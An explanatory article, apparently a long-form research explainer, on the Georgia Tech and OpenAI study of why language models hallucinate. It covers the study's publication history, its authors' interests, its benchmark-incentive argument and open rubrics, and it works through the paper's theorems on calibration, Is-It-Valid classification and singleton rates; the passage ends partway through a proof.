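# Why language models hallucinate: the Georgia Tech and OpenAI study

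## The study and the background needed to follow it

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their hallucinations range from wrong birthdays to references for articles that don't exist, and are hard to spot because they read like the true answers around them. Developers have made hallucinations much rarer since the early models but have not eliminated them.

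On 13 November 2026 the Georgia Institute of Technology publicised a mathematical explanation of why language models hallucinate and a proposal to change how developers test them. The announcement, *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, is largely a profile of one of the researchers, Santosh Vempala. In outline, the explanation is that models guess because the usual tests mark "I don't know" as wrong. The proposed remedy is the "open rubric", a test question that includes its scoring rules.

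### A new announcement of an older study

Much of this research was already public when Georgia Tech called it new. The journal Nature received the manuscript on 1 July 2025. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) set out most of the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint (a version made public before peer review) released on 4 September 2025. The next day OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a plain-language account, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). Georgia Tech publicised the work in October 2025 in an article titled *From Socrates to ChatGPT*.

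Nature accepted the paper on 15 April 2026, put it online on 22 April and printed it on 28 May. This peer-reviewed version is Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. By the November announcement, the argument had been public for fourteen months and the final text for nearly seven.

### The authors and their interests

The paper has four authors. Adam Tauman Kalai, who drafted it, was a research scientist at OpenAI. FAR.AI, a research organisation, still listed Kalai in that post on its profile page, *Adam Kalai*, in January 2026. By November, Georgia Tech was describing Kalai as a cofounder of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI). RESI is a nonprofit that wants developers to specify an AI system's safety properties in advance and achieve them through mechanisms that people can analyse before the system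 is deployed.

Both versions list Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang as OpenAI researchers, but the Nature version also gives Zhang's present address as Isara Laboratories in San Francisco. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI backs a nine-month-old startup building swarms of AI agents*, Zhang left OpenAI in June 2025 to co-found Isara, which develops software for coordinating thousands of AI programs on one task. Vempala remains at Georgia Tech, where he holds a chair in computing and works on algorithms and high-dimensional geometry.

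In the Nature paper's declaration of competing interests, Kalai and colleagues state that Kalai, Nachum and Zhang "are (or were)" OpenAI employees and that Zhang now works for Isara. The Next Web reported that OpenAI is among Isara's investors, which the declaration does not mention. Vempala declares no competing interests. A National Science Foundation award and a Simons Investigator award helped fund his part of the work.

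OpenAI sells models that are ranked by the tests the paper examines, so it has a stake in how those tests are scored. This hardly matters for the proofs, since anyone with the training can check them, and Vempala developed them jointly with Kalai. It matters more for the parts that involved judgement. Kalai and Zhang chose which tests to examine, and Kalai and Nachum designed the experiments. In one of the paper's examples, an OpenAI model scores slightly below an older one on a standard measure because it declines to answer more often. But both models are OpenAI's, and the data and code for the experiments are public, so outsiders can rerun them.

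### Language models, pretraining and post-training

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it attaches a probability to every word that might come next. To write, the program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

P(the cat sat) = P(the) × P(cat, given "the") × P(sat, given "the cat")

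In practice the units are tokens, which are often fragments of words. One model splits the name DEEPSEEK into D, EEP, SEE and K. The difference does not affect the proofs, and Kalai and colleagues mostly speak of words.

Companies build such a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers over a huge body of text so that it gives a high probability to whichever word came next. This produces a base model. OpenAI points out that nobody labels the sentences in the training text as true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language from which to approximate the overall pattern. Given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a base model will tend to continue with a date, because dates follow such words. Whether the date is right depends on whether the training text contained it, and perhaps on how often.

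Post-training covers everything after that, and it turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues say that this and related methods have reduced hallucination, including the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Kalai told Georgia Tech that "post-training can and should teach the model not to guess randomly" on obscure facts, such as the birthdays of people's pets. The puzzle is why it has only partly done so after years of effort.

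### Benchmarks, leaderboards and abstentions

The study's answer to that puzzle concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the results. The most important one for this study is SimpleQA, which has 4,326 short factual questions. Others include SWE-bench, which has 2,294 software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields.

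A leaderboard ranks models by their results on one or more benchmarks. The Open LLM Leaderboard, for example, averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks until updates stopped in 2025. Most people see benchmark results on leaderboards, since few have time to read about hundreds of separate tests. Kalai and colleagues note that developers in effect optimise for these scores throughout their work, when they select data, architectures and algorithms.

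An abstention is a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know" or a request for more context. For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI sorts responses into correct answers, errors and abstentions. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, so errors and abstentions both count as failures.

Suppose one model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines to answer the other 30. A second model never declines, and gets 62 right and 38 wrong. The second model has higher accuracy and would rank higher on a leaderboard, but it gives almost four times as many wrong answers.

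### What counts as a hallucination

The Nature paper opens with a test from 11 November 2025, when Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, wrote that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, then gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from Anthropic, gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek began its answer with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

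All three expansions are made up. A diagram in the paper includes a more sensible candidate, the Production Guild of Great Britain. None of the chatbots abstained, and none asked where the user had seen the letters, as a reliable human assistant probably would have. The detail about the stock exchange is typical of the problem because it makes the answer sound researched but is also wrong.

The preprint opens with a different example, Kalai's birthday. On 11 May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. This is arguably the cleaner example, because the prompt allowed the model not to answer and it answered anyway. The three answers also differ, so at least two had to be wrong whatever the real date was.

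GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama also answered incorrectly when asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, university and year, and none had the title or the year right. Developers have released newer models since all of these trials, so the examples are best taken as illustrations of the kind of error, not as a measure of how common it is today.

In each of these cases the answer conflicts with facts about the world. Researchers call this an extrinsic hallucination, a term that also covers answers that contradict the training data. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt, so a reader can catch it without looking anything up. The preprint's example is a request to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which has one. In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and Kalai and colleagues got similar results from Meta's assistant and Claude 3.7 Sonnet,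 with answers as high as 6 and 7. The two kinds can overlap. Claude's expansion of PGGB is factually wrong, and its initials don't match the letters in the question.

The mathematics covers both kinds because it does not depend on a precise definition of hallucination. Deciding what counts as one can be difficult in practice, for example when a response makes several vague claims at once. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and proving results about errors in general. A misspelt greeting can be an error in this sense without being a hallucination. To apply the results to hallucination, we can define errors as plausible texts that contain at least one falsehood. This rule is blunt because it treats a long biography with a single wrong date the same as a page that is entirely invented. It works better for tests such as SimpleQA,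 where an answer is typically a name or a date, than for essays.

### The argument, and how it changed between versions

The thesis is that pretraining creates the errors and scoring by accuracy preserves them. Even if every sentence in the training text were true, a base model would still produce falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern and that the text rarely repeats. These errors persist because developers compare and select their models using tests that never give a point for declining to answer, so a model can only gain by guessing.

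Georgia Tech's announcement gives a slightly lopsided picture of this. It presents the work as a study of post-training and credits the point about unavoidable errors to a theorem that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. But a large part of the Nature paper is about pretraining, and one of its theorems extends the 2024 result to cover questions and abstentions. The announcement also describes open rubrics as an easy way for developers to reduce hallucination in post-training, which goes further than the paper's evidence. Kalai and colleagues used open rubrics only to test finished models, not to train any.

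The preprint and the Nature version make the same case, but the Nature version puts more weight on incentives. The title changed from a question about causes to a statement about evaluation, which fits this emphasis. The theorems are also numbered differently. For instance, the preprint's Theorem 2 is Theorem 3 in the Nature version.

The Nature version also renames the proposal and widens its scope somewhat. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues proposed "explicit confidence targets". Each question would specify how confident the model should be before answering and the penalty for a mistake. The Nature version instead uses the term "open rubric", which covers any question that makes clear to the test-taker how errors and abstentions are scored. This includes questions that specify no penalty for wrong answers, so that a best guess is welcome.

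The largest addition is an experiment that compares open rubrics with ordinary scoring on four models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Kalai and colleagues ran its queries in February 2026, seven months after Nature received the manuscript, so they must have added the printed results during peer review.

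## How producing true text is tied to recognising it

The claim that pretraining on error-free text still leads to falsehoods is harder to prove than it sounds, because some language models never produce any. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe three such models. One answers "I don't know" to everything, another copies out a random passage of its error-free training text, and a third matches the real distribution of language exactly, although no developer could collect enough text to train it. A proof therefore has to show that models err when they approximate the overall distribution of text from a limited sample, which is what pretraining aims to do.

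The proof is a reduction, a standard way in computer science to show that one task is at least as hard as another. Here it shows that producing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Any model that produces text can also serve as a rough detector of valid text, and if the detector is bad, the model must produce errors.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. "There are 2 D's in LADDER" and an honest "I don't know" belong to V, while "There are 3 L's in SPELL" belongs to E.

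The training text comes from a probability distribution over these texts, called p, and the model has its own distribution over them, p̂ (read "p-hat"). If the training text is error-free, p gives E a total probability of zero. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E, which is the chance that a text the model produces is an error.

The Is-It-Valid problem works like an exam. For each item, the examiner tosses a fair coin. On heads, the examiner draws a text from p, and the right label is "valid". On tails, the examiner picks a text from E, with every error equally likely, and the right label is "error". The test-taker sees only the text. A test-taker who labelled everything "valid" or guessed at random would get half the items wrong.

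A language model can be turned into a classifier by using the probability it assigns to each text. The classifier labels a text "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and "error" otherwise. This threshold is the probability each error would have if a model produced only errors, all with equal probability. The share of exam items that the classifier gets wrong is err_iiv. Nobody needs to run the exam, since its only purpose is to connect the two tasks.

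### Theorem 1 and its terms

Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any model and any error-free training distribution,

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The main term is 2 × err_iiv, so if the classifier gets 10% of the exam wrong, the model must produce errors at least 20% of the time, minus the two corrections. The factor is 2 because valid texts make up only half of the exam, so rejecting 20% of them gets only 10% of the exam wrong. The factor could not be much larger, because err_iiv is close to 1/2 when the data contain no pattern to learn, and err cannot exceed 1.

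The first correction, |V|/|E|, is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. For example, a question about someone's birthday, answered in a fixed format, has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

The second correction, δ, measures calibration. Let T be the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. Then δ is the gap between how often the model's own output falls in T and how often training text does:

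δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

An auditor could estimate δ by taking a sample of each and counting.

Theorem 1 depends on the model being trained to fit a distribution, not on how it works inside or on its producing text one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues point out in the preprint that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

The theorem also helps to explain why base models make some errors and not others. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so misspelt texts are easy to tell from valid ones. This keeps err_iiv low, and the theorem then gives no reason to expect spelling errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so err_iiv is high for dates that were not in the training text. But the theorem gives only a minimum error rate, so a low err_iiv does not guarantee that a model makes few errors.

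### Three models and one birthday

In a December 2025 talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala roughly summarised the theorem as "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate". He added that this can't be quite right, since a model could always say "I don't know". The corrections account for this, as the example of a single question about a birthday shows.

Suppose first that the only valid response is the correct date, and that a model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore labels every date an error. It is right about the wrong dates and wrong about the correct one, which makes up half the exam, so err_iiv = 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so T is empty and δ = 0. The bound is

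err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 = 363/364

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which differs from the theorem's figure by less than one part in 100,000, so the theorem can be nearly exact.

Now suppose that "I don't know" is also valid, and that the model always gives this response while the training text always gives the date. The classifier still rejects the correct date, so err_iiv is again 1/2. But T now contains "I don't know", which makes up all of the model's output and none of the training text, so δ = 1. The bound is 1 − 2/364 − 1, which is slightly below zero, so it allows a model to avoid all errors by departing from its training text, as this one does.

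Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem. If the text gives the date 40% of the time and otherwise abstains, a model that always abstains has δ = 0.4 and err_iiv = 0.2. Twice err_iiv equals δ, so the bound again falls just below zero. A calibrated model trained on the same text would have to give a date about 40% of the time, and if it could not tell which date was right, nearly all of those answers would be wrong.

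However, a high δ does not guarantee accuracy. A model that always answers "1 January" when the correct date is in autumn has an error rate of 100%. But its output has nothing in common with the training text, so δ = 1 and the bound is zero. Miscalibration is necessary to avoid all errors on patternless facts, but it is not sufficient.

### The version with questions, and its proof

Chatbots respond to prompts, so Kalai and colleagues prove a more general result, Theorem 2, which includes Theorem 1 as a special case. Each example is now a pair consisting of a prompt c and a response r. A distribution μ gives the probability of each prompt. On tails, the examiner draws a prompt from μ and then picks one of its wrong responses at random.

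Let K be the smallest number of wrong responses that any prompt has, and k the largest number of valid ones. The classifier accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/K for that prompt. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − k/K − δ

The proof splits the pairs into those above the threshold and those at or below it.

Above the threshold, the classifier's only mistakes are wrong responses that it accepts. Each appears in the exam with probability at most μ(c)/(2K), because the examiner picks a wrong response only when the coin lands tails, and then from at least K of them. The model produces the same response with probability above μ(c)/K, because the response is above the threshold. Each such response therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

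At or below the threshold, the classifier's only mistakes are valid responses that it rejects. This part takes four steps:

1. The valid half of the exam comes from the training distribution. Twice the weight of these mistakes is therefore the share of training text at or below the threshold. Call this share b.
2. By the definition of δ, the model's own output falls at or below the threshold with a probability of at least b − δ.
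3. Little of that output can be valid. Each prompt has at most k valid responses, and each of those in this region has a probability of at most 1/K, which makes k/K in total.
4. The rest of the output in this region must be errors, with a total probability of at least b − δ − k/K.

Adding the two parts gives the theorem. For example, suppose that 30% of the training text falls at or below the threshold, δ is 2% and k/K is 1%. The model must then produce errors from this region at least 27% of the time, because it has to put probability on low-rated responses to match the training text, and few of those responses are valid.

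### Why pretraining makes δ small

Everything so far holds for any model. To apply it to pretrained models, Kalai and colleagues have to show that pretraining makes δ small.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares the model to a weather forecaster. A minimal test of a forecaster is whether the average forecast chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rains. A stricter test makes the same comparison only for days when the forecast was above some level, such as 60%. In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid proposed a much stricter test, in which it must rain on 10% of the days with a 10% forecast, 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on. The condition on δ resembles the test with a single cut-off, so it is fairly weak.

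Passing these tests takes little knowledge. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning passes all of them, including Dawid's. Likewise, the model that spread its probability evenly over 365 dates had a δ of zero but was almost always wrong.

Pretraining pushes towards calibration because of the quantity that it minimises, the cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, and it is high when the model gives a low probability to text that actually occurs. Suppose that 70% of the training text falls in T but the model gives T only 60% of its probability. We can multiply the probability of every text in T by some number s and then scale all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. This changes the loss by

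−p(T) × log s + log(1 + (s − 1) × p̂(T))

At s = 1, where nothing has changed, the slope of this expression is p̂(T) − p(T), or −0.1 in the example, and its size is δ. Because the slope is negative, raising s a little lowers the loss. The loss is lowest when s is about 1.56, which raises the model's share for T to 70%.

Whenever δ is not zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss. A training procedure that makes repeated small improvements should find it if the model is flexible enough to approximate the rescaling. The model need not be the best possible one. A model that always abstains has an infinite loss on text that gives answers, because it assigns those answers zero probability, so pretraining would quickly move away from it.

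Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025) provide some of the best independent evidence in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They proved a more general link between calibration and loss. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence in those cases would reduce its loss. They argue that pretraining should already have made such easy improvements. To test this, they ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence.

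Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned step by step before answering were underconfident. Many post-trained models were also miscalibrated, usually overconfident. This measure of confidence differs from δ, the term in the theorem, so the results support the mechanism but don't measure δ itself.

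In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it. According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), studies consistently find base models better calibrated than models trained to follow instructions.

The theorem therefore mainly constrains base models. In a finished chatbot, δ may be large enough that the bound permits any error rate, including zero. This is why Kalai and colleagues consider hallucination inevitable only for base models.

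### Errors that are not gaps in knowledge

Many hallucinations concern facts that appear once or never in the training text. But the reduction applies to anything that makes valid text hard to recognise, and research on classification has identified several other causes of this difficulty.

#### Models that cannot represent the task

A type of model may be unable to represent a task however much data it has. Let opt be the lowest err_iiv that any model of a given type can reach with any threshold. Replacing err_iiv with opt in Theorem 2 gives a floor for every model of that type. It is of little use when there are few wrong responses, because k/K is then large. For multiple-choice questions with one valid response and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a cleaner result, Theorem 4. If every question has at least C choices, then

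err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

The proof by Kalai and colleagues uses a threshold picked at random between 0 and 1. A response with a probability of 0.3 has a 30% chance of being above the threshold. The classifier therefore rejects the correct answer exactly as often as the model fails to give it, which contributes err/2 to the expected exam error. Wrong answers contribute at most err/(2(C − 1)), because the model's probability of error is spread over at least C − 1 of them. At least one threshold has an error no higher than this average, and no threshold has an error below opt, so the theorem follows.

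Calibration plays no part in this proof. Theorem 4 therefore also applies to post-trained models, as long as they have to pick an answer.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the previous two. Their example has two prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and two possible endings, "her mind" and "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it gives each ending the same probability after both prompts. Any threshold on that probability therefore classifies each ending the same way after both prompts, and is wrong for one of them. So opt = 1/2, and with C = 2 the error rate is at least 1/2. Fixing this requires a longer window rather than more text alone, but the amount of text that such models need grows exponentially with the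 length of the window.

#### Letter counting and tokens

Kalai and colleagues also attribute letter-counting errors to a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, spelt the word out letter by letter and found the single D. In the preprint, they assume that the two models had similar training data and conclude that R1 is a better model for this task. In the Nature version, they say that tokens are poorly suited to counting letters.

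Tokens probably don't fully explain why models miscount letters. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) includes a short proof that splitting a word into tokens need not lose any information about its letters. The number of Ds in a word is the sum of the Ds in its tokens, and a model has a finite vocabulary, so it could in principle store the count for each token and add them up.

Some evidence suggests that models do hold this information. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested open models from three families on 10,000 letter-counting prompts, whose correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3. The models scored close to 33%, which is chance. Gemma and Qwen models overwhelmingly gave one fixed answer, typically 1. Yet simple classifiers could extract information about the letters from the models' early and middle layers. Components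 in the last layers then lowered the probability of the correct answer.

The models were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and had to answer immediately without reasoning. Still, the result suggests that such models can represent the task but fail to use that representation. The reduction covers this case too, since a model that is capable of a task can still be a bad fit for it. But because of this result, letter counting is a weaker example than the trigram model of a failure to represent a task.

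#### Limited memory

A model can also fail on facts that were in its training text, because it has limited room to store them. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, studied this by assuming perfect data and treating every statement outside the training set as false, so that there were no unseen facts. They asked how a model with fixed memory should assign confidence to statements that follow no pattern, when true statements are very rare among plausible ones.

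Guo and Li proved that the best strategy for a model with limited memory, measured by a loss like the one in pretraining, is to give every fact the same high confidence and to give some falsehoods that confidence too. Forgetting some facts, or being moderately unsure of all of them, does worse. With 10 bits of memory per fact, about 1 in 1,000 falsehoods (1 in 2¹⁰) gets this high confidence, which amounts to millions if there are billions of plausible falsehoods. No confidence threshold can exclude them without also excluding the facts. When Guo and Li trained small models on 15,145 random strings of letters, some false strings received the same high confidence as the true ones.

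This result complements the one by Kalai and colleagues. In their setting, a calibrated model must put probability on facts absent from its training data. Guo and Li call this a fundamentally different regime.

#### Hard computations, unfamiliar questions and false data

Some questions have answers that nobody can compute in a reasonable time. The preprint's example is a prompt that asks for the decryption of a coded message. If the encryption is secure, no efficient method can tell a correct decryption from a random one much better than chance, so err_iiv is close to 1/2. Kalai and colleagues show that a model must then give wrong decryptions with a probability of at least

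1 − β − 2/(M − 1) − δ

Here M is the number of possible messages, and β measures how far the classifier beats chance, from 0 for random guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy. With a million possible messages and β = 0.01, a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong about 99% of the time. "I don't know" is also a valid response, but a calibrated model would rarely use it if the training text always gives the decryption.

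The preprint discusses two further causes of hallucination without proving theorems about them. One is a prompt unlike anything in the training text. For example, a model asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier may follow the more common pattern in which lead is the heavier material. The other is false training text, which models can copy. Kalai and colleagues consider this too obvious to need formal analysis.

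### How much depends on the assumptions

#### Error-free training text

Real training text contains plenty of falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues say that one may expect even higher error rates as a result, which is plausible but is not part of the theorem. The bound itself survives fairly well. Suppose that a share η of the training text is false, and that the examiner draws the valid half of the exam from the true remainder. The same proof then gives

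err ≥ 2 × (1 − η) × err_iiv − k/K − δ

If 10% of the text is false, the main term shrinks by a tenth at most.

#### A finite set of plausible texts

Kalai and colleagues assume a finite set for simplicity. Most strings of letters are gibberish, but the theorem still holds if gibberish forms a third category that counts towards the model's error rate and never appears in the exam.

The ratio of valid responses to errors matters more. Different wordings need not affect it. If every birthday can be worded in 20 ways, there are 20 times as many valid responses and 20 times as many errors. But Theorem 2 divides the largest number of valid responses for any prompt by the smallest number of errors for any prompt, so a single true-or-false question with one wrong answer makes the bound useless for the whole collection. The theorem therefore works best for sets of similar questions, such as birthdays.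 It is harder to apply to essays, where nobody can count the valid responses.

Results for infinite sets need different methods. In one line of work, an algorithm sees examples from an unknown infinite language and has to produce new ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that, for any error rate above one half, there are collections of languages for which no algorithm can do better than that rate, even if it produces only a narrow part of the language. Errors can therefore be unavoidable for infinite sets too. But these collections are worst cases built for the proof, so they give little indication of how often a real model errs.

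#### Errors picked at random

Every error in the exam is equally likely, but models' own mistakes tend to cluster. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) reports how evenly three models' wrong programs were spread over different behaviours, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. The scores were 0.65 for GPT-4o, 0.57 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

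The theorem still holds when errors cluster, because the random errors are part of how the exam works and the model can err in any way. But clustering can make the bound too low, and for popular misconceptions the true error rate could be far above it. If a model gives a 30% probability to one tempting falsehood, its error rate rises by 0.3, but err_iiv barely changes because that falsehood is only one of many the examiner might pick.

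#### Errors that depend on hidden context

The theorem also assumes that the prompt and response are enough to decide whether the response is valid. In the preprint's example, a user asks about phones but means landlines. An answer about mobile phones is wrong for this user, but nothing in the prompt or response shows this. The theory does not cover such misunderstandings.

#### The same questions in training and in use

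In Theorem 2, Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text is a set of valid dialogues whose prompts come from the same distribution as users' questions. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it does not hold, but they do not prove that errors would increase.

The assumption matters most for δ. The rescaling argument shows that a model should be calibrated on average over its training text. It could still be overconfident about birthdays and underconfident about capital cities, with the errors cancelling out. To conclude that a base model must err on birthdays, we need δ to be small specifically for birthdays. Nakkiran and colleagues have the same gap in their theory, which they fill by assuming that each set of test questions resembles a reasonably large part of the training text. Their experiments suggest that this assumption is often good enough, since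 base models that answered directly were well calibrated on each of four sets of questions, two on trivia and facts and two on mathematics.

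## Facts that appear only once in the training data

Theorem 1 links a model's error rate to how often it would fail to tell valid text from errors, but doesn't give a value for that failure rate. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate it by counting the facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of the training examples on a subject contain such a fact, a calibrated model should give false answers on that subject at least about 20% of the time. The link between the two percentages is based on a statistical estimate from the 1950s.

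### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose a birdwatcher records 20 birds: seven sparrows, five pigeons, four robins, and one each of wren, jay, heron and kestrel. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list. The estimate is the share of sightings whose species appears only once, which here is 4 out of 20, or 20%. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

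To see why it works, we can cross one sighting off the list and ask whether that bird would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 19. The wren would have been new, but a robin would not, because three robins remain. If we do this for every sighting in turn, four of the 20 birds would have been new. Someone with 19 sightings should therefore expect the next bird to be new about 20% of the time, and the chance is about the same after 20 sightings.

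Statisticians call the true probability of seeing something new the missing mass. The estimate doesn't require knowing how common each species is, but the observations must be independent draws from the same population. It is rough for 20 birds but accurate for large samples. Kalai and colleagues use an earlier result which guarantees that an estimate from 100 million observations has a 99% chance of being within 0.0006 of the missing mass.

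Vempala explained the idea to Georgia Tech using a collection of Pokémon cards. If many of your cards are unique, he said, "you are still missing a large fraction of the overall set of cards". Strictly, the estimate gives the chance that the next card is new, not the share of card types that are missing. These can differ a lot because the missing cards tend to be rare.

### The 2024 theorem

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) applied this estimate to language models. One of their examples is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A good text predictor has to give such sentences some probability, which helps a phone keyboard suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But when a model uses the same probabilities to write a post, it will almost certainly describe a lunch that never happened, because possible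 lunches vastly outnumber real ones.

In their simple setting, each training document states at most one fact, all the stated facts are true, and false statements far outnumber true ones. The most important assumption is that, after training, every statement the model has not seen is equally likely to be true, which rules out patterns in the facts. Someone who eats the same lunch every day would break this assumption, because a model could learn the habit and guess correctly.

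The missing mass is the probability that the next true document states a fact that was not in the training data. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about that much probability in total. Nearly all of these statements are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

Kalai and Vempala call a fact that appears once a "monofact". The Nature paper uses the word singleton, and calls the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples the singleton rate. In these terms, the 2024 theorem is that with a probability of at least 99%,

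hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. Miscalibration is a stricter measure than δ because it compares the model's probabilities with the true ones across many probability bands. It also applies to the facts a text states, not to its individual words. Kalai and Vempala chose this approach because old trigram models were well calibrated word by word but wrote mostly gibberish.

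If half of all posts about lunches appear only once, the theorem implies that a calibrated model would make up about half of the lunches it describes. No general lower bound could be much higher, because Kalai and Vempala describe an almost perfectly calibrated algorithm whose hallucination rate is no higher than the singleton rate. It memorises the training facts and also produces random unseen statements with a total probability equal to the singleton rate. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, restate the result more simply, saying that a calibrated model's hallucination rate in this setting roughly equals the missing mass.

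### Adding questions and abstentions

The 2024 theorem covers a model that writes without a prompt and never declines to answer. Theorem 3 in the Nature paper adds prompts and abstentions. It uses what Kalai and colleagues call the arbitrary-facts model. Each question has a set of possible answers, such as the 365 dates for a birthday, and the correct one is chosen at random, independently of other questions. Knowing a million birthdays therefore doesn't help predict the next one. When a question appears in the training text, the response is the correct answer with some fixed probability and otherwise an abstention. Some questions, such as Einstein's birthday, appear much more often than others.

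The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that are answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N, the number of training examples. An example whose response is an abstention counts towards N but not as an answer.

The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, which is easy to confuse with the share of facts that appear only once. Suppose there are ten training examples about birthdays. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give the birthday of a different person who appears only in their own obituary. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, even though half of the four people appear only once. The Nature paper's illustration, in which "20% of birthday facts appear exactly once", could be read either way, but by the paper's definition the 20% is a share of training examples. The resulting error rate is a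 share of the questions asked, and people ask about famous birthdays more often.

Kalai and Vempala doubt that a corpus covering the whole web would be free of singletons, the facts that appear only once. One reason is that developers remove duplicates from training data. The other is that in many datasets a few items are very common, most are rare, and a constant share of the distinct items appears exactly once however large the dataset grows. Even so, the singleton rate, which is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, can fall as the corpus grows. Suppose a corpus grows from 1 million to 100 million examples while the number of distinct facts grows from 500,000 to 5 million. If half of the facts are singletons in both cases, the singleton rate falls from 25% to 2.5%.

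Theorem 3 has two parts. First, for any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

As before, K is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Second, there is an efficient algorithm that produces a perfectly calibrated model for which, again with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≤ sr − sr/(K′ + 1) + 13/√N

Here K′ is the largest number of wrong answers that any question has.

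The new bound covers questions and is also much more useful than the 2024 bound for facts with a moderate number of wrong answers. For birthdays, the third term of the 2024 formula would be 300/364, or 0.82, and subtracting it would leave no positive lower bound for any singleton rate below 82%. The corresponding term in Theorem 3 is 2/364, or about 0.005.

### Drawing the answer after training

The lower bound on errors depends on questions whose answers are missing from the training data, because a model could memorise all the others. Training cannot depend on the missing answers, so Kalai and colleagues can treat each one as if it were drawn only after training has finished, without changing any of the probabilities.

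By that time the model can no longer change, and neither can the classifier built from it. Take one unseen birthday, and suppose that the classifier accepts m of the 365 dates and rejects the others. Someone now draws the correct date at random. The chance that the classifier rejects it is (365 − m)/365. The chance that it accepts a randomly picked wrong date is m/365. Valid responses and errors each make up half of the Is-It-Valid exam, so the expected error on this question is

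1/2 × (365 − m)/365 + 1/2 × m/365 = 1/2

The m cancels out, so the classifier does no better on average than a coin toss, whether it accepts every date, no dates or any selection of them.

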